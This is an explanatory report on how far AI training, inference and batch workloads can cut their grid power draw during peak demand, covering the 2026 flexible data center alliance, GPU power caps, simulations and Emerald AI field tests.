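# How Far AI Training and Inference Can Cut Their Power Use When the Grid Is Strained

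## The alliance's proposal and the grid terms behind it

The AI Energy Management Alliance (AEMA) is a coalition of technology and energy companies in the United States that promotes flexible data centers. *Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI launch flexible data center consortium* (Deutscher, 2026) defines a flexible data center as one that takes less power whenever the grid is strained. Google, the chip designer Nvidia, and the startup Emerald AI, whose software lowers the power use of computing clusters, launched the alliance on 16 September 2026. Under their proposal, a data center commits to drawing less from the grid when supply is tight, and in return it gets its connection sooner or gets a larger one.

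The alliance has 21 members, made up of three founders and 18 launch partners, according to the launch announcement as reported in *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026). The partners are the AI developer Anthropic, the chipmaker Analog Devices, the utility National Grid, the power producers AES, Constellation, NRG and RWE, and Calibrant Energy, Camus, ClearPath, Encoord, Fluence, Generate Capital, GridUnity, PassKey, Splight, Verrus and Voltus. Other published counts are lower. *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026) gives 20 companies and organizations. Varun Sivaram, the founder and chief executive of Emerald AI, gives 18 in his Fortune column, *Data centers can be good citizens* (2026), because he leaves out the founders.

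The coalition shares its initials with an earlier group, the Advanced Energy Management Alliance (AEMA). Companies that paid customers to use less electricity at busy times founded that group in February 2014, and pv magazine's *Demand response alliance launched* (2014) lists EnerNOC, Comverge, Johnson Controls, IPKeys and Landis+Gyr among them. Sivaram told reporters that the earlier AEMA had become largely inactive, so Harder calls the 2026 launch a relaunch. Frank Lacey, the new executive director, was vice chair of the 2014 group while working at Comverge, according to the trade outlet Greentech Media.

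Those companies were in the business of demand response, in which customers are rewarded for cutting or shifting their demand when asked. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, describes two forms of it. In some programs, the grid operator directly switches off a customer's cooling equipment or industrial process. In others, the customer can choose whether to take part in an announced event. About 9.3 million American customers were enrolled in 2014, so the idea isn't new. But the reward has changed. The 2014 group wanted policies that would compensate customers for managing their energy use, whereas the 2026 group mainly wants faster access to power.

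That change raises the standard a cut has to meet. If a factory paid for demand response fails to cut its power use one afternoon, the operator withholds the payment and calls on someone else. But a utility may have connected a data center and left a power line unbuilt because it expected the site to cut its use at the peak. If the site doesn't, the utility is short of equipment. Sivaram agrees, and told Harder and other reporters that sites should qualify only if their ability to cut demand is "verifiable and enforceable". Fortune (2026) had earlier compared the arrangement to the passes that let visitors skip the line at Disney parks. Sivaram called it a "flexible-load fast track".

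### What the alliance asks for, and why now

Nvidia's statement of the principles, Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, makes four requests:

- Utilities and data centers should settle three obligations before a site connects: when it must cut its demand, how it must respond to an emergency, and how it must "ride through" a brief disturbance, meaning stay connected and not drop off the grid all at once.
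- The industry should standardize technical requirements, performance metrics and the sharing of operating data.
- Customers who make credible and verifiable commitments to flexibility should get a faster path to connection.
- The cost of connecting a site should reflect its actual effects on the system, including upgrades that its flexibility avoids.

The requests for early rules and common standards respond to a lack of common operating guidelines. Three months before the launch, Trabish (2026) found in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that data center companies and utilities were both willing to negotiate but were still looking for such guidelines. Deutscher reports that the alliance's first priority is to develop best practices that builders can adopt before new facilities switch on.

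Much of the political pressure comes from concern about electricity prices. The AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute interviewed 3,424 adults between 7 and 24 July 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Harder reports that 84% of them were concerned about the effect of data centers on local electricity prices, and that 79% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans would require developers to pay for the grid upgrades their sites need. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that most respondents also supported limiting the number of new facilities, although half expected data centers to be at least somewhat good for jobs and technology. The poll does not show whether data centers have raised anyone's bill. While respondents favored making developers pay for upgrades, the alliance wants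 to avoid some upgrades and have flexible sites credited for it.

Sivaram's column makes the fullest case for the exchange. It says a new American data center can wait a decade or more for a grid connection because utilities must have enough capacity for the hour of highest demand. Much of that capacity is idle at other times, and average grid utilization is only 50%. A data center that cuts its power use when the grid is most strained avoids triggering the most expensive upgrades and still buys a great deal of electricity the rest of the time. Sivaram argues that the alternative is worse for everyone. Developers who cannot get a connection are already building campuses with their own power plants, which makes AI more expensive, competes with utilities for the same turbines and transformers, and deprives the public grid of customers whose payments could have held rates down.

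To show that the idea works, Sivaram points to six demonstrations by Emerald AI and Nvidia, Google's demand response portfolio of roughly a gigawatt, and a site of nearly 100 megawatts in Virginia that was due to open in late 2026. In June 2026, federal regulators told the regional grid operators to look at new options for large flexible customers.

All three founders stand to gain if the argument succeeds. Emerald AI sells the software, Google builds data centers, and Nvidia's chip sales depend on data centers getting power. Nvidia has also invested in Emerald AI since the startup's first funding round, as RCR Wireless' *Emerald AI launches after raising $24.5M in seed funding* describes. Several partners also had a commercial interest before the launch. AES and Constellation were among six companies that NVIDIA (2026) announced in March 2026 were already working with Nvidia and Emerald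 AI on data centers that connect faster and support the grid. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with no commercial stake, though they don't make the argument wrong.

### Why utilities build for the peak

Power is the rate at which a customer uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A data center drawing 100 MW around the clock uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes. In one hour it uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy.

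Power plants have to produce electricity at almost the same moment that customers use it, because batteries can still store only a small part of what a large grid consumes. Utilities therefore need enough equipment to meet peak demand, the highest demand of the year or season, rather than average demand. In much of the United States, the peak comes on a hot afternoon because of air conditioning. In colder regions, it may come on a winter morning. Equipment built for those hours is used less at other times.

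Suppose a utility has 10,000 MW of capacity and its customers use 5,000 MW on average, which matches Sivaram's figure of 50%. If a new 500 MW data center runs at full power all year, average demand rises to 5,500 MW, but the peak also rises by 500 MW, and the utility may have to build more capacity. If the data center instead draws nothing from the grid in the few hours when demand is near its maximum, average demand still rises to almost 5,500 MW, but the peak does not change. The utility then sells about 10% more electricity from the same plants and lines.

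Higher utilization can lower rates because most of a grid's cost is fixed, and selling more electricity spreads that cost over more units. Sivaram cites an estimate by the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, that each 10 percent gain in utilization lowers rates by about 3.4 percent. If that means a tenth more use of the same equipment, the 500 MW site above would achieve it. If it means ten percentage points, from 50% to 60%, the utility would need twice as much new load. Either way, other customers benefit only if the data center pays more than the extra cost of serving it.

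Not all of the idle capacity implied by the 50% figure is available on request. Solar farms produce nothing at night, and plant owners shut their units for maintenance in spring and autumn because demand is low then. The figure is also an average, so it gives little information about how many hours a year supply is tight, or how tight it is. The proposal depends on those hours being few.

### What happens when a data center asks to connect

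Interconnection is the study, agreement and construction that connect a large customer to the grid. In the study, planning engineers add the new site to a computer model of the grid at the full power its owner has requested. They run the model for the hours of heaviest demand, then run it again with one line, transformer or power plant out of service, because a grid has to survive the sudden loss of any single large component. If any equipment overloads in these runs, the engineers specify an upgrade, and the site usually waits until that work is finished.

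The alliance objects to the assumption that a site will always need the full power it requests. In NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*, Sivaram says that operators assume a 500 MW AI site will always require access to all 500 MW. Parker writes that the traditional process was designed for facilities with flat, static demand. Such demand, which the grid must be able to serve in every hour, is called firm load. Both descriptions come from companies that want the practice changed, but planners have a sensible reason for it. If they count on a site to cut back and it doesn't, the grid could run short of power during a heat wave.

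The study may find two kinds of shortage, because grid capacity can mean either generation capacity, the combined output that power plants can deliver, or line capacity, the amount of power that lines and transformers can carry to customers. A plant 200 miles away can serve a data center if the lines between them have room, so generation is sufficient if the region as a whole has enough plants running in the hours when supply is tightest. Every line heats up as it carries more power, and past a certain limit it sags or is damaged. Line capacity can run short locally, and one overloaded transformer near the site can delay a connection even in a region with plenty of power plants.

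A promise to cut demand has to match the type of shortage. If the region is short of generation, operators can usually predict the shortage from a weather forecast, and a site may have hours of warning before it must reduce its draw for an afternoon. A shortage of line capacity may occur at another time of day, or only after a neighboring line fails, and then the site may have minutes or less to respond. Cutting 25 MW on the hottest afternoon of the year does little to relieve a line that overloads on a spring evening while another is out for repair.

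### Three kinds of AI work

How easily a data center can make such a cut from its computing depends on what the chips are doing. Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw most of an AI data center's power. An operator can set a power cap, a limit on how much power a GPU may draw, which slows the GPU. The effects of slowing or stopping differ among three kinds of work.

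Training is computing that builds or improves an AI model. A large training job runs on thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Each chip processes its share of the data, then the chips exchange results and begin the next round together, so one slow group holds back the rest. No customer is waiting for an answer, which makes training an obvious candidate for slowing down. The job also saves checkpoints at intervals, so after an interruption it can resume from the latest one and lose only the work done since. Deutscher gives the example of scheduling training runs to avoid an afternoon when household demand will peak. That is possible for a run of a few hours, but a three-month summer run will overlap with every peak of the season. The operator then has to slow or pause it, leaving very expensive chips partly idle while competitors continue training.

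Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. It is interactive when a user or a program is waiting for the answer, and any delay affects them immediately. A person using a chatbot sees the words arrive more slowly, and a software agent that calls a model hundreds of times to finish one task accumulates hundreds of small delays. The operator cannot choose when requests arrive, and working people send many of theirs on the same weekday afternoons when air conditioners are running. But the operator can send a request to a data center in another region, since an answer computed a few hundred miles away reaches the user almost as quickly.

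Batch work has a deadline but does not have to start immediately. A company might want a model to sort a million old documents by Monday morning, or a laboratory might want to score a new model on a long list of test problems overnight. Moving such a job from five in the afternoon to eleven at night does not affect the customer if it still finishes on time. But the job still needs free GPUs at eleven, and a data center that keeps every GPU busy day and night has none. Postponing a job there makes another job run late or not at all.

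### Four ways to draw less from the grid

A data center can keep a promise of flexibility by changing its computing. The alliance's members mention three other ways: discharging batteries, running generators on site, and moving work to another data center. If a site that normally draws 100 MW must cut its draw by 25 MW for three hours, the local grid supplies 75 MW under any of the four methods, but what happens at the site differs greatly.

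| Method | Computing at the site | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, pause or postpone work | Falls until the site needs only 75 MW | How much of the work can wait |
| Discharge batteries | Carries on at 100 MW | Stored energy: three hours at 25 MW takes 75 MWh, which the site must later buy back from the grid |
| Run on-site generators | Carries on at 100 MW | Fuel, and permits for exhaust and noise |
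| Move work to another site | Falls here and rises elsewhere | Free chips, and spare power, at the other site |

The value of moving work to another data center depends on what the grid is short of. If a local line is overloaded, moving the work to a data center on the far side of that line solves the problem. Moving it within the same region does not help when the whole region is short of generation, because the same power plants must still supply it.

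Parker describes the alliance as "technology-neutral and performance-based". It wants regulators to judge a site by how fast, how long and how predictably it responds, and by how it behaves in an emergency, whatever hardware or software it uses. This is reasonable for a utility, because a megawatt freed by a battery is as useful as one freed by pausing a training job, for as long as the battery lasts. But it makes the alliance's claims broader than claims about AI workloads. A data center with enough batteries could qualify for faster connection without ever slowing its GPUs, and its record would then not be evidence of whether training or inference can reduce their power use.

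### Two claims and one worked example

Sivaram's column makes two testable claims. The first is that data centers can reduce their power use in the rare hours of grid stress while protecting the performance of critical AI work. The second is that if AI data centers were "just moderately flexible" in the grid's worst hours, the United States could fit 100 GW of them on the grid it already has, a figure based on a separate calculation. Either claim could be true without the other. Training jobs might pause without harm at a site that still can't connect because a power line is missing, and batteries might free up grid capacity without any change to the computing.

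If the 100 MW data center in the table can always cut 25% at the peak, the grid still has to provide 75 MW of firm supply. In general, a site of size P that can reliably cut a share d of its demand needs P × (1 − d) of firm supply. A utility with 75 MW to spare at its peak could therefore accept either an inflexible site of 75 MW or a flexible one of 100 MW, which is a third larger. A utility with nothing to spare at its peak could not accept even the flexible site, unless the site covered the remaining 75 MW from its own batteries or generators.

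The word "always" is important. If the site cuts its power by 25% in nine events out of ten, but by only 10% in the tenth because its chips are busy with urgent work, the utility is 15 MW short that day. Duration also matters, because the 75 MWh battery in the table can cover the cut for only three hours. If a heat wave strains the grid for six hours, the battery runs out halfway through and the site has to reduce its computing for the rest.

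The 25% in this example is the depth of curtailment. Curtailment is a cut in grid power made at the grid operator's request or under a contract, and its depth is the share of the site's power that is cut in a given hour. Emerald AI and its partners reported the same 25% cut from a field test on 256 GPUs in Phoenix. The curtailment rate is the energy cut over a whole year, as a share of what the site would use if it ran at full power all year. If the site cuts 25 MW for three hours on each of 20 days, it gives up 1,500 MWh over 60 hours, out of the 876,000 MWh it could use in a year. Its curtailment rate is 0.17%. A site that cut its grid draw to zero in the same 60 hours would have a rate of only 0.68%, and it would need no firm supply in those hours.

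A cut that is a very small percentage over the year can therefore be very deep in the hours that count, and "moderately flexible" could describe either the annual percentage or the depth in those hours. The difference is large for the 100 GW claim. If a thousand sites of 100 MW each cut their use by 25% at the peak, they would still need 75 GW of firm supply, which is more than Britain's current peak winter demand. If the grid had no spare capacity in its worst hour, all thousand sites would have to stop drawing power from it for that hour.

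## Engineering analysis: which AI work can be slowed, paused or moved

A data center that has to cut the power it takes from the grid without using batteries or generators can slow its work, stop it or send it elsewhere. Slowing disrupts the work least and is usually done with a power cap.

### How a power cap slows a GPU

A GPU computes in time with an internal clock that ticks more than a billion times a second. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and the power that goes into computing grows roughly with the clock speed multiplied by the square of the voltage. When an operator caps a 700 W chip at 500 W, a controller on the chip lowers the clock speed and voltage until the chip draws no more than 500 W. The job keeps running but takes longer.

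Because the voltage falls along with the clock speed, power at first falls faster than speed. If voltage and clock speed both drop by 10%, the chip computes 10% more slowly, but the power that goes into computing drops by about 27% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73). At lower power caps, each further loss of speed saves less power, because the voltage eventually reaches a minimum and memory and other parts of the chip keep drawing power however slow the clock is.

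*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) measured how power caps affect the speed of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the H200, using a benchmark that multiplies large tables of numbers, the main operation in AI. Raising the cap from 200 to 400 W made the chips much faster, but between 500 and 700 W each further step added only about 10%. The H100's speed on an image-recognition model leveled off in the same way in *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026). The H200's speed kept rising more steadily, so the same cap may slow some chips more than others.

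The effect of a power cap also depends on the job. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a language model answering a single request on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips produced about 48 tokens (word fragments) a second at caps of 600, 500 and 400 W, because memory rather than arithmetic limited its speed. At 300 W the rate fell by a factor of 3.1, and each token took 2.5 times as much energy as at 400 W. The chips drew only about 420 W when the cap was too high to limit them, so the 400 W cap cut their power by only about 5% without slowing the model.

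At the lowest power levels, speed can fall by as large a percentage as power. Acun, Hankendi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Power Consumption Flexibility of AI Data Centers for Demand Response Participation*, timed short training jobs on servers with four older Nvidia P100 chips. One job took 1,242 seconds at 742 W and 4,921 seconds at 200 W. Power fell to 27% of its maximum, and speed fell to 25%.

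### Slowing or pausing a training job

A large training job runs only as fast as its slowest chip. Suppose each of 1,000 GPUs takes one second per round. If a power cap slows one of them to 1.25 seconds, the other 999 have to wait for it, and the whole job runs at 80% of its speed. The operator therefore has to slow all the chips together. Setting the same cap on every chip may not slow them equally, because *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* found that speed under a cap varied considerably even when power stayed at the limit.

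*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) includes this constraint in its model of data centers on a power grid. It distinguishes pre-training, which builds a model from scratch, from fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a smaller dataset. A pre-training cluster has to run at one speed, but fine-tuning jobs occupy only a few GPUs each, so an operator can slow some of them and reach almost any intermediate power level.

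The model allows pre-training to slow by up to 50%, fine-tuning by up to 25%, and delay-tolerant inference by up to 10%. Liu and colleagues take their curves relating power to speed from measurements by the team behind Emerald AI's Phoenix field test, the subject of *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025). On those curves, pre-training can fall to 51.9% of its normal power and delay-tolerant inference to 78.4%. This gap comes largely from the speed limits that Liu and colleagues chose, so it doesn't show that training is more flexible by nature. Slowing inference by 10% cuts its power by 22%, while slowing pre-training by 50% cuts its power by 48%.

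The study simulated one day on a small test grid with a 300 MW training site and two 50 MW inference sites, none with its own batteries. Its main result was that training supplied 177 MWh, or 84.1%, of the reduction in energy use. But training would otherwise have used about 90% of the three sites' energy, so it cut a smaller share of its own use (2.5%) than inference did (4.0%). Training did have more room to cut further. Its deepest cut was 65 MW, and the assumed limits would have allowed 144 MW, whereas the two inference sites together never cut more than 5.6 MW. The simulated training was all pre-training, so the result doesn't cover fine-tuning.

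An operator can also pause the job. The GPUs save a checkpoint, stop computing and drop to idle power. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts idle power at roughly 10% to 20% of rated power. When the grid event ends, the GPUs load the checkpoint and resume. With enough warning, the operator saves just before stopping and loses only the time needed to save, wait and restart. Without warning, the operator also loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which averages half the interval between saves. For a 10,000-GPU job that saves every hour, that average loss would be about 5,000 GPU-hours.

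Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, applies the same rule to a four-hour event. The repeated half hour equals 12.5% of the computing that the site put off, so the site uses more energy in total than if it had never paused. By the same reasoning, an unannounced one-hour pause would waste 50%. Liu and colleagues assume that saving a run's progress takes 15 to 30 minutes, which looks long, since they also report that Meta's Llama 3 training run saved at most 4 GB per GPU.

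A deep cap and a pause lose similar amounts of training progress per MWh freed. If a 50 MW training job is capped to 52% of its power during a four-hour grid event, it runs at half speed, so it loses two hours of progress and frees 96 MWh. If the job is paused instead and draws 15% of its power while idle, it loses four hours and frees 170 MWh. The cap therefore loses about 75 seconds of progress per MWh and the pause about 85, not counting any time to save and restart. A light cap loses much less progress per MWh than either, so it is the better choice when the utility can manage with a smaller cut.

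Pausing is most disruptive for a frontier training run, the months-long job that produces a company's most capable model, because any delay can push back the release. Small experiments are easier to interrupt. An operator running a hundred can pause fifty of them, and a failed restart affects only one. Pausing an experiment can still delay research even though no customer is involved, because someone is usually waiting for the result to decide what to try next.

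### What interactive inference can give up

A person waiting for an answer notices the wait for the first token and then the gap between tokens. *AI Inference-Aware Optimal Power Flow* (Ma, Qiu and Liu, 2026) allows 80 milliseconds for the first token and typically 36.3 milliseconds between tokens. That is about 28 tokens a second, much faster than people read, so a reader might not notice a slightly slower stream. The delays would still add up for a software agent.

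One way to use that slack is to run more requests at once on fewer GPUs. (The number of requests a GPU handles together is called its batch size, which is unrelated to batch work.) Patel and colleagues found that an H100's power use jumps when it takes its first request, then climbs slowly as others join. Twenty requests on one GPU, with a second GPU idle, therefore use less power than ten on each. Every user gets a slower answer, and the saving depends on leaving the emptied GPUs idle.

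Shrinking the batch size also lowers power, but only because the GPUs do less work. *Inference as Flexibility* (Liang, 2026) simulates an operator cutting the batch size from 256 to 8 while a training job starts up. Without a battery, token output over the simulated period fell by 29%. At a busy site, the requests that no longer fit would have to wait or go elsewhere.

Sending requests to a smaller model reduces the computing needed for each answer. Patel and colleagues simulated a site with 10,000 H100 GPUs, three quarters of them running a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and the rest running one with 24 billion. The large model needed four GPUs to answer seven requests a second, while the small one answered 6.25 a second on a single GPU, so each request took a little over a quarter as much GPU time on the small model.

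In a simulation using a week of real chat traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, the site averaged 7.3 MW. If either model could answer every request, routing requests to the small model could cut power use by 1.19 MW, or 16%. If only half the requests could go to either model, the cut was about half as large. The site reached 90% of the intended cut in about ten seconds, because the operator sends new requests to the small model while those already in progress finish.

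Customers may notice the switch if the small model answers the flexible requests less well than the larger one, which the simulation did not test. Someone paying for the larger model might object even if the answers are equally good. The site also had spare capacity, using only 60% in the busiest five minutes of the week. When traffic is heavier, the small model's GPUs fill up and can't take more requests. With half the requests flexible, the available cut averaged 0.6 MW over the week but only 0.49 MW in the busy evening hours.

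Lower numerical precision is a related option. A model that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16 takes half the memory and moves half as much data for every token, so fewer GPUs can serve the same users. The answers may be slightly less accurate. Patel and colleagues mention this as an extension of their method but do not simulate it. A company that already serves its models at low precision to save money would gain little more from this option during an event.

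Routing a request to another region usually affects the customer least, if the distance is modest. In Ma and colleagues' model, processing the user's prompt takes 40 of the 80 milliseconds allowed before the first token, leaving 40 for the network round trip. That was enough to move requests from Northern Virginia to Ohio and western Pennsylvania. Rules on where personal data may go can prevent some moves. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, which penalized remote processing, the operator moved only 0.72% of delay-tolerant requests and no interactive ones.

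### Postponing batch work

Batch customers have already agreed to wait for their results. Ma and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's Batch API, whose users let requests finish within a set window. How much power an operator can free by delaying these jobs depends on how long they can wait and whether the operator can interrupt them once they have started.

In *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers*, Su, Du and Wang (2026) calculated how much of a GPU cluster's demand of about 540 kW an operator could move out of a 25-minute window in mid-afternoon. They used one day of jobs from records that the Chinese company Alibaba published in 2020. If each job waited no longer than its waiting time in the original records allowed, the operator could move 10.8 kW, or about 2%. If each job could also wait for an extra period as long as its own running time, the operator could move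 32.5 kW, which they give as about 7%, but had to move 78 jobs by an average of almost two and a half hours.

Deeper cuts also ended sooner. When jobs could be delayed by an intermediate amount, the cluster could hold a 10 kW cut for 340 minutes but a 20 kW cut for only 120. These figures are low partly because, in the model, the operator can't interrupt a job once it has started, so a cluster whose jobs save checkpoints could do better.

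A longer window for postponing work doesn't always help the grid. Ma and colleagues found that a six-hour window gave the full relief at the grid's daily peak. Windows of up to 12 hours saved more money, but they packed the postponed work into a few cheap hours at night. With long windows, the data centers' own peak demand was higher than with no postponement.

### From simulated percentages to dependable megawatts

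A much larger figure, 18% to 55%, comes from the Boston University simulation by Acun and colleagues. It measures regulation reserve, a service in which a site raises and lowers its power around an average to follow a signal that the grid operator updates every two seconds. A site that averages 50 MW and offers a 40% reserve swings between 30 and 70 MW. When its power is high, it catches up on work delayed while power was low. Utility Dive repeated the figure as the flexibility that training and inference can offer, but did not explain which service it measures.

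During a heat wave, power must stay low for hours, with no high-power phase in which jobs can catch up. Acun and colleagues found reductions of at most 20% for such an event, even with long delays allowed. Training jobs met the quality target if about 90% of them finished within four to five times their shortest possible running time, including time in the queue. For inference the limit was 4.5 to 6 times, and all of those jobs were batch-style, with no user waiting. The simulation scaled measurements on the old P100 chips up to 1,000 servers, of which 20% to 40% were free on average.

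Li analyzed Alibaba's 2026 records from a GPU fleet in commercial use. The records cover 155,410 GPUs over 185 days and list each job's type and priority, but they contain no power readings. Li estimated power from how heavily the jobs used the chips, which gave an average of 55.8 MW for the whole facility. Li counted only low-priority jobs as available for an immediate cut, because Alibaba's scheduler can already interrupt them at short notice.

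Those jobs accounted for 5.99 MW, but 2.44 MW of that was idle draw that would remain after they stopped. The other 3.55 MW was 12.1% of the power used to run jobs on GPUs and 6.35% of the facility's total power, which also covers ordinary processors, cooling and unused chips.

A utility needs to know how large a power cut it can rely on nearly every time, so Li also calculated how much of this work was running continuously. For 95% of possible starting times, at least 2.51 MW was available for one hour, 2.32 MW for four hours, and 1.95 MW for a full day. The four-hour figure is about 4% of the facility's power, and it assumes that every eligible job stops and the scheduler leaves the freed GPUs idle.

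Postponing jobs that had not yet started added almost nothing. Li counted newly arrived high-priority jobs that had waited at least an hour in the queue, and they averaged 0.008 MW. This estimate is based on how long the jobs actually waited, and they might have been able to wait much longer.

Another 33% of the computing power went to high-priority training and batch inference. A power cap could slow that work without stopping it, but Li's estimate excludes capping. The 6.35% is therefore best read as what Alibaba's existing priority rules would make available at once. It is the most realistic of these estimates and probably the most cautious, but it comes from a single company.

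### How the mix changes the answer at a 100 MW site

A hypothetical 100 MW site uses 50 MW for training, 20 MW for batch work and 30 MW for interactive inference. The operator caps training at 52% of its normal power, which saves 24 MW. Pausing all the batch work saves another 17 MW, because its idle GPUs still draw 15% of their normal power. Interactive inference continues as normal. The site's draw falls by 41 MW, to 59 MW, without a battery or generator. Meanwhile, training runs at about half speed and batch customers wait.

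In general, the cut is 0.48 times the training power plus 0.85 times the batch power, so the result depends heavily on the mix:

| Site | Training (MW) | Batch work (MW) | Interactive inference (MW) | Possible cut (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50 | 20 | 30 | 41 |
| Mostly training | 90 | 10 | 0 | 52 |
| Mostly interactive inference | 10 | 10 | 80 | 13 |
| Inference with many batch customers | 10 | 40 | 50 | 39 |

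The 41 MW cut depends as much on other assumptions. If the company will accept only a 10% slowdown in training, and training then saves power at the rate that Liu and colleagues use for delay-tolerant inference, the cut falls to 28 MW. If instead the paused GPUs keep drawing 41% of their former power, as in Li's estimate for Alibaba's low-priority jobs, the cut is 36 MW. The example also assigns every megawatt to one of the three kinds of work, whereas Liang treats 35% of a site's power as a constant base load. If the same share of this site's power couldn't respond, the cut would be 27 MW.

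### How AI companies divide their computing

No company publishes the mix of training and inference at each of its sites, so the best evidence comes from spending. The research group Epoch AI used press reports on Anthropic's finances to estimate that the company spent about $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of roughly 60 to 40.

The large training runs that grid studies tend to model use a minority of research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs that produced released models took 9.6% of research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released.

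Suppose the 100 MW site split its spending between research and inference as Anthropic does, split its research spending as OpenAI does, and used power in proportion to spending. About 6 MW would go to final training runs, 54 MW to experiments and other research, and 40 MW to inference. If the operator could pause all 54 MW of experiments and other research, the site could cut 49 MW without touching inference. If the researchers refused any interruption, it could cut only 3 MW, by capping the final runs. The size of the possible cut therefore depends more on how urgent the experiments are than on anything about the final runs, and the simulations do not cover that urgency.

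The leading developers are also not typical of AI computing as a whole. Ma and colleagues cite an estimate that inference makes up 80% to 90% of AI computing demand. Both that estimate and Anthropic's 60–40 split can be true, because five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI. The company figures may also be out of date. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The split between research and inference may have changed as the total grew.

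The mix of training and inference also changes during the day. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a source who said Anthropic schedules training around its customers' peak hours to reduce costs. If those hours overlap with the grid's peak, as they may on a summer afternoon, the site will have less training to slow when the utility asks it to cut power. A contract based on the average mix over a year would then commit the site to a larger cut than it could deliver at those hours.

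### Catch-up demand and sudden power swings

Postponed work has to be done later. Li calculated that cutting the Alibaba fleet's power by 2.32 MW for four hours would leave 10.4 MWh of computing to make up, including repeated work. Catching up would take four and a half hours if the fleet used extra power equal to 10% of what its other jobs draw. The operator could then make a four-hour cut every eight and a half hours, or about 20 times a week.

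This assumes that the fleet has spare GPUs after the event. A site without them can't make up the lost computing time, so its power use won't rise above normal afterward. Sites with spare GPUs will draw more power than normal for some hours. If many of them resume work at once, they could create a new peak, so utilities may want to stagger their return.

Large training jobs also change their power use abruptly without any request from grid operators. When thousands of synchronized GPUs stop computing to save a checkpoint, their power use drops together, and it jumps back when they resume. Liu and colleagues cite a measurement by NERC, the organization that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, on a 50 MW block of a 200 MW training site. The block's power use changed by nearly half its rating in about a quarter of a second, which is faster than power plants can follow.

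Telling the grid operator when checkpoints will happen helps only if the timing is accurate. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of planning for checkpoints in 100 random scenarios on their small test grid. When the plan was based on fixed checkpoint times, the operator had to cut off some customers in 89 scenarios, compared with eight when the plan ignored checkpoints. When the plan allowed for a range of times, the operator avoided cutoffs in all 100.

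Starting a job or ending a curtailment also causes a power swing. Alberta's grid operator says it may limit large data centers to changes of 10 MW per minute, so the 100 MW site above would need at least four minutes to restore its 41 MW. Liang simulated a 150 MW site under the same limit, with 52.5 MW of training starting up alongside 45 MW of inference. A battery discharging at up to 29 MW could keep the site almost entirely within the limit. Reducing inference at the same time lowered the battery's peak discharge to 14 MW and the energy it supplied by 71%, but the site produced 19% fewer tokens than with the battery alone.

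Inference alone could not keep the site within the limit, which it exceeded for 90 seconds as power rose and 33 seconds as it fell. When training stops suddenly, the operator would have to raise inference power to fill the gap, and GPUs already serving near their latency limit have little room to do so. The simulated swing was probably harsher than a typical one, because Liang scaled up the power profile of one 64-GPU fine-tuning job to represent all the training at the site, as if every job had started in the same second.

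## Controlled tests on working GPU clusters

The best-documented attempts to cut an AI cluster's power on request come from Emerald AI. Its software, Conductor, has controlled clusters of Nvidia chips in Arizona, London, Virginia and Oregon. Nvidia took part in these tests, as did EPRI, a research institute that works with electric utilities and runs DCFlex, a program on flexible data centers.

| Test | Hardware | Work running | Cut in power |
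|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 A100 GPUs | Training, fine-tuning and inference | 25% for three hours |
| London, December 2025 | 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, 130 kW | Mostly fine-tuning | 10% to 40%, for up to ten hours |
| Virginia to Illinois | 80 H100 GPUs at each site | Inference, with artificial requests | Virginia chips capped at 375 W for three hours |
| Oregon, announced March 2026 | 144 GB300 GPUs | A mix that Nvidia specified | 20% to more than 25%, with one event lasting 24 hours |

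The tests in Phoenix, London and Virginia cut power entirely by adjusting the computing load, without using batteries or generators. Latitude Media reported that the Phoenix testers had no access to the site's cooling or backup power.

### How Conductor chooses which jobs to slow

A utility's request specifies the size of the cut, when it starts, how long it lasts, and how quickly power must fall and recover. Conductor turns the request into instructions for individual jobs, within limits both sides agreed on beforehand. Mansi Shah, Emerald AI's head of product, told Utility Dive that the utility defines the largest cut, the shortest notice, how often it can request cuts, and how long they can last. The data center sets minimums that protect its critical jobs.

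The software then has to predict how much power each possible action would free and how much it would slow the jobs. In Phoenix, engineers profiled every job in advance, and a simulator used the profiles to compare possible responses. Its predictions of the cluster's power use were typically off by 4.5%. In London, Conductor refined its predictions based on how each type of job responded.

Conductor can cap the power of a job's GPUs, pause the job, or move it to fewer GPUs. A training job has to save a checkpoint before a pause or a move. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, the Phoenix paper, treats the time this takes as negligible because grid events are infrequent and training jobs often run for days.

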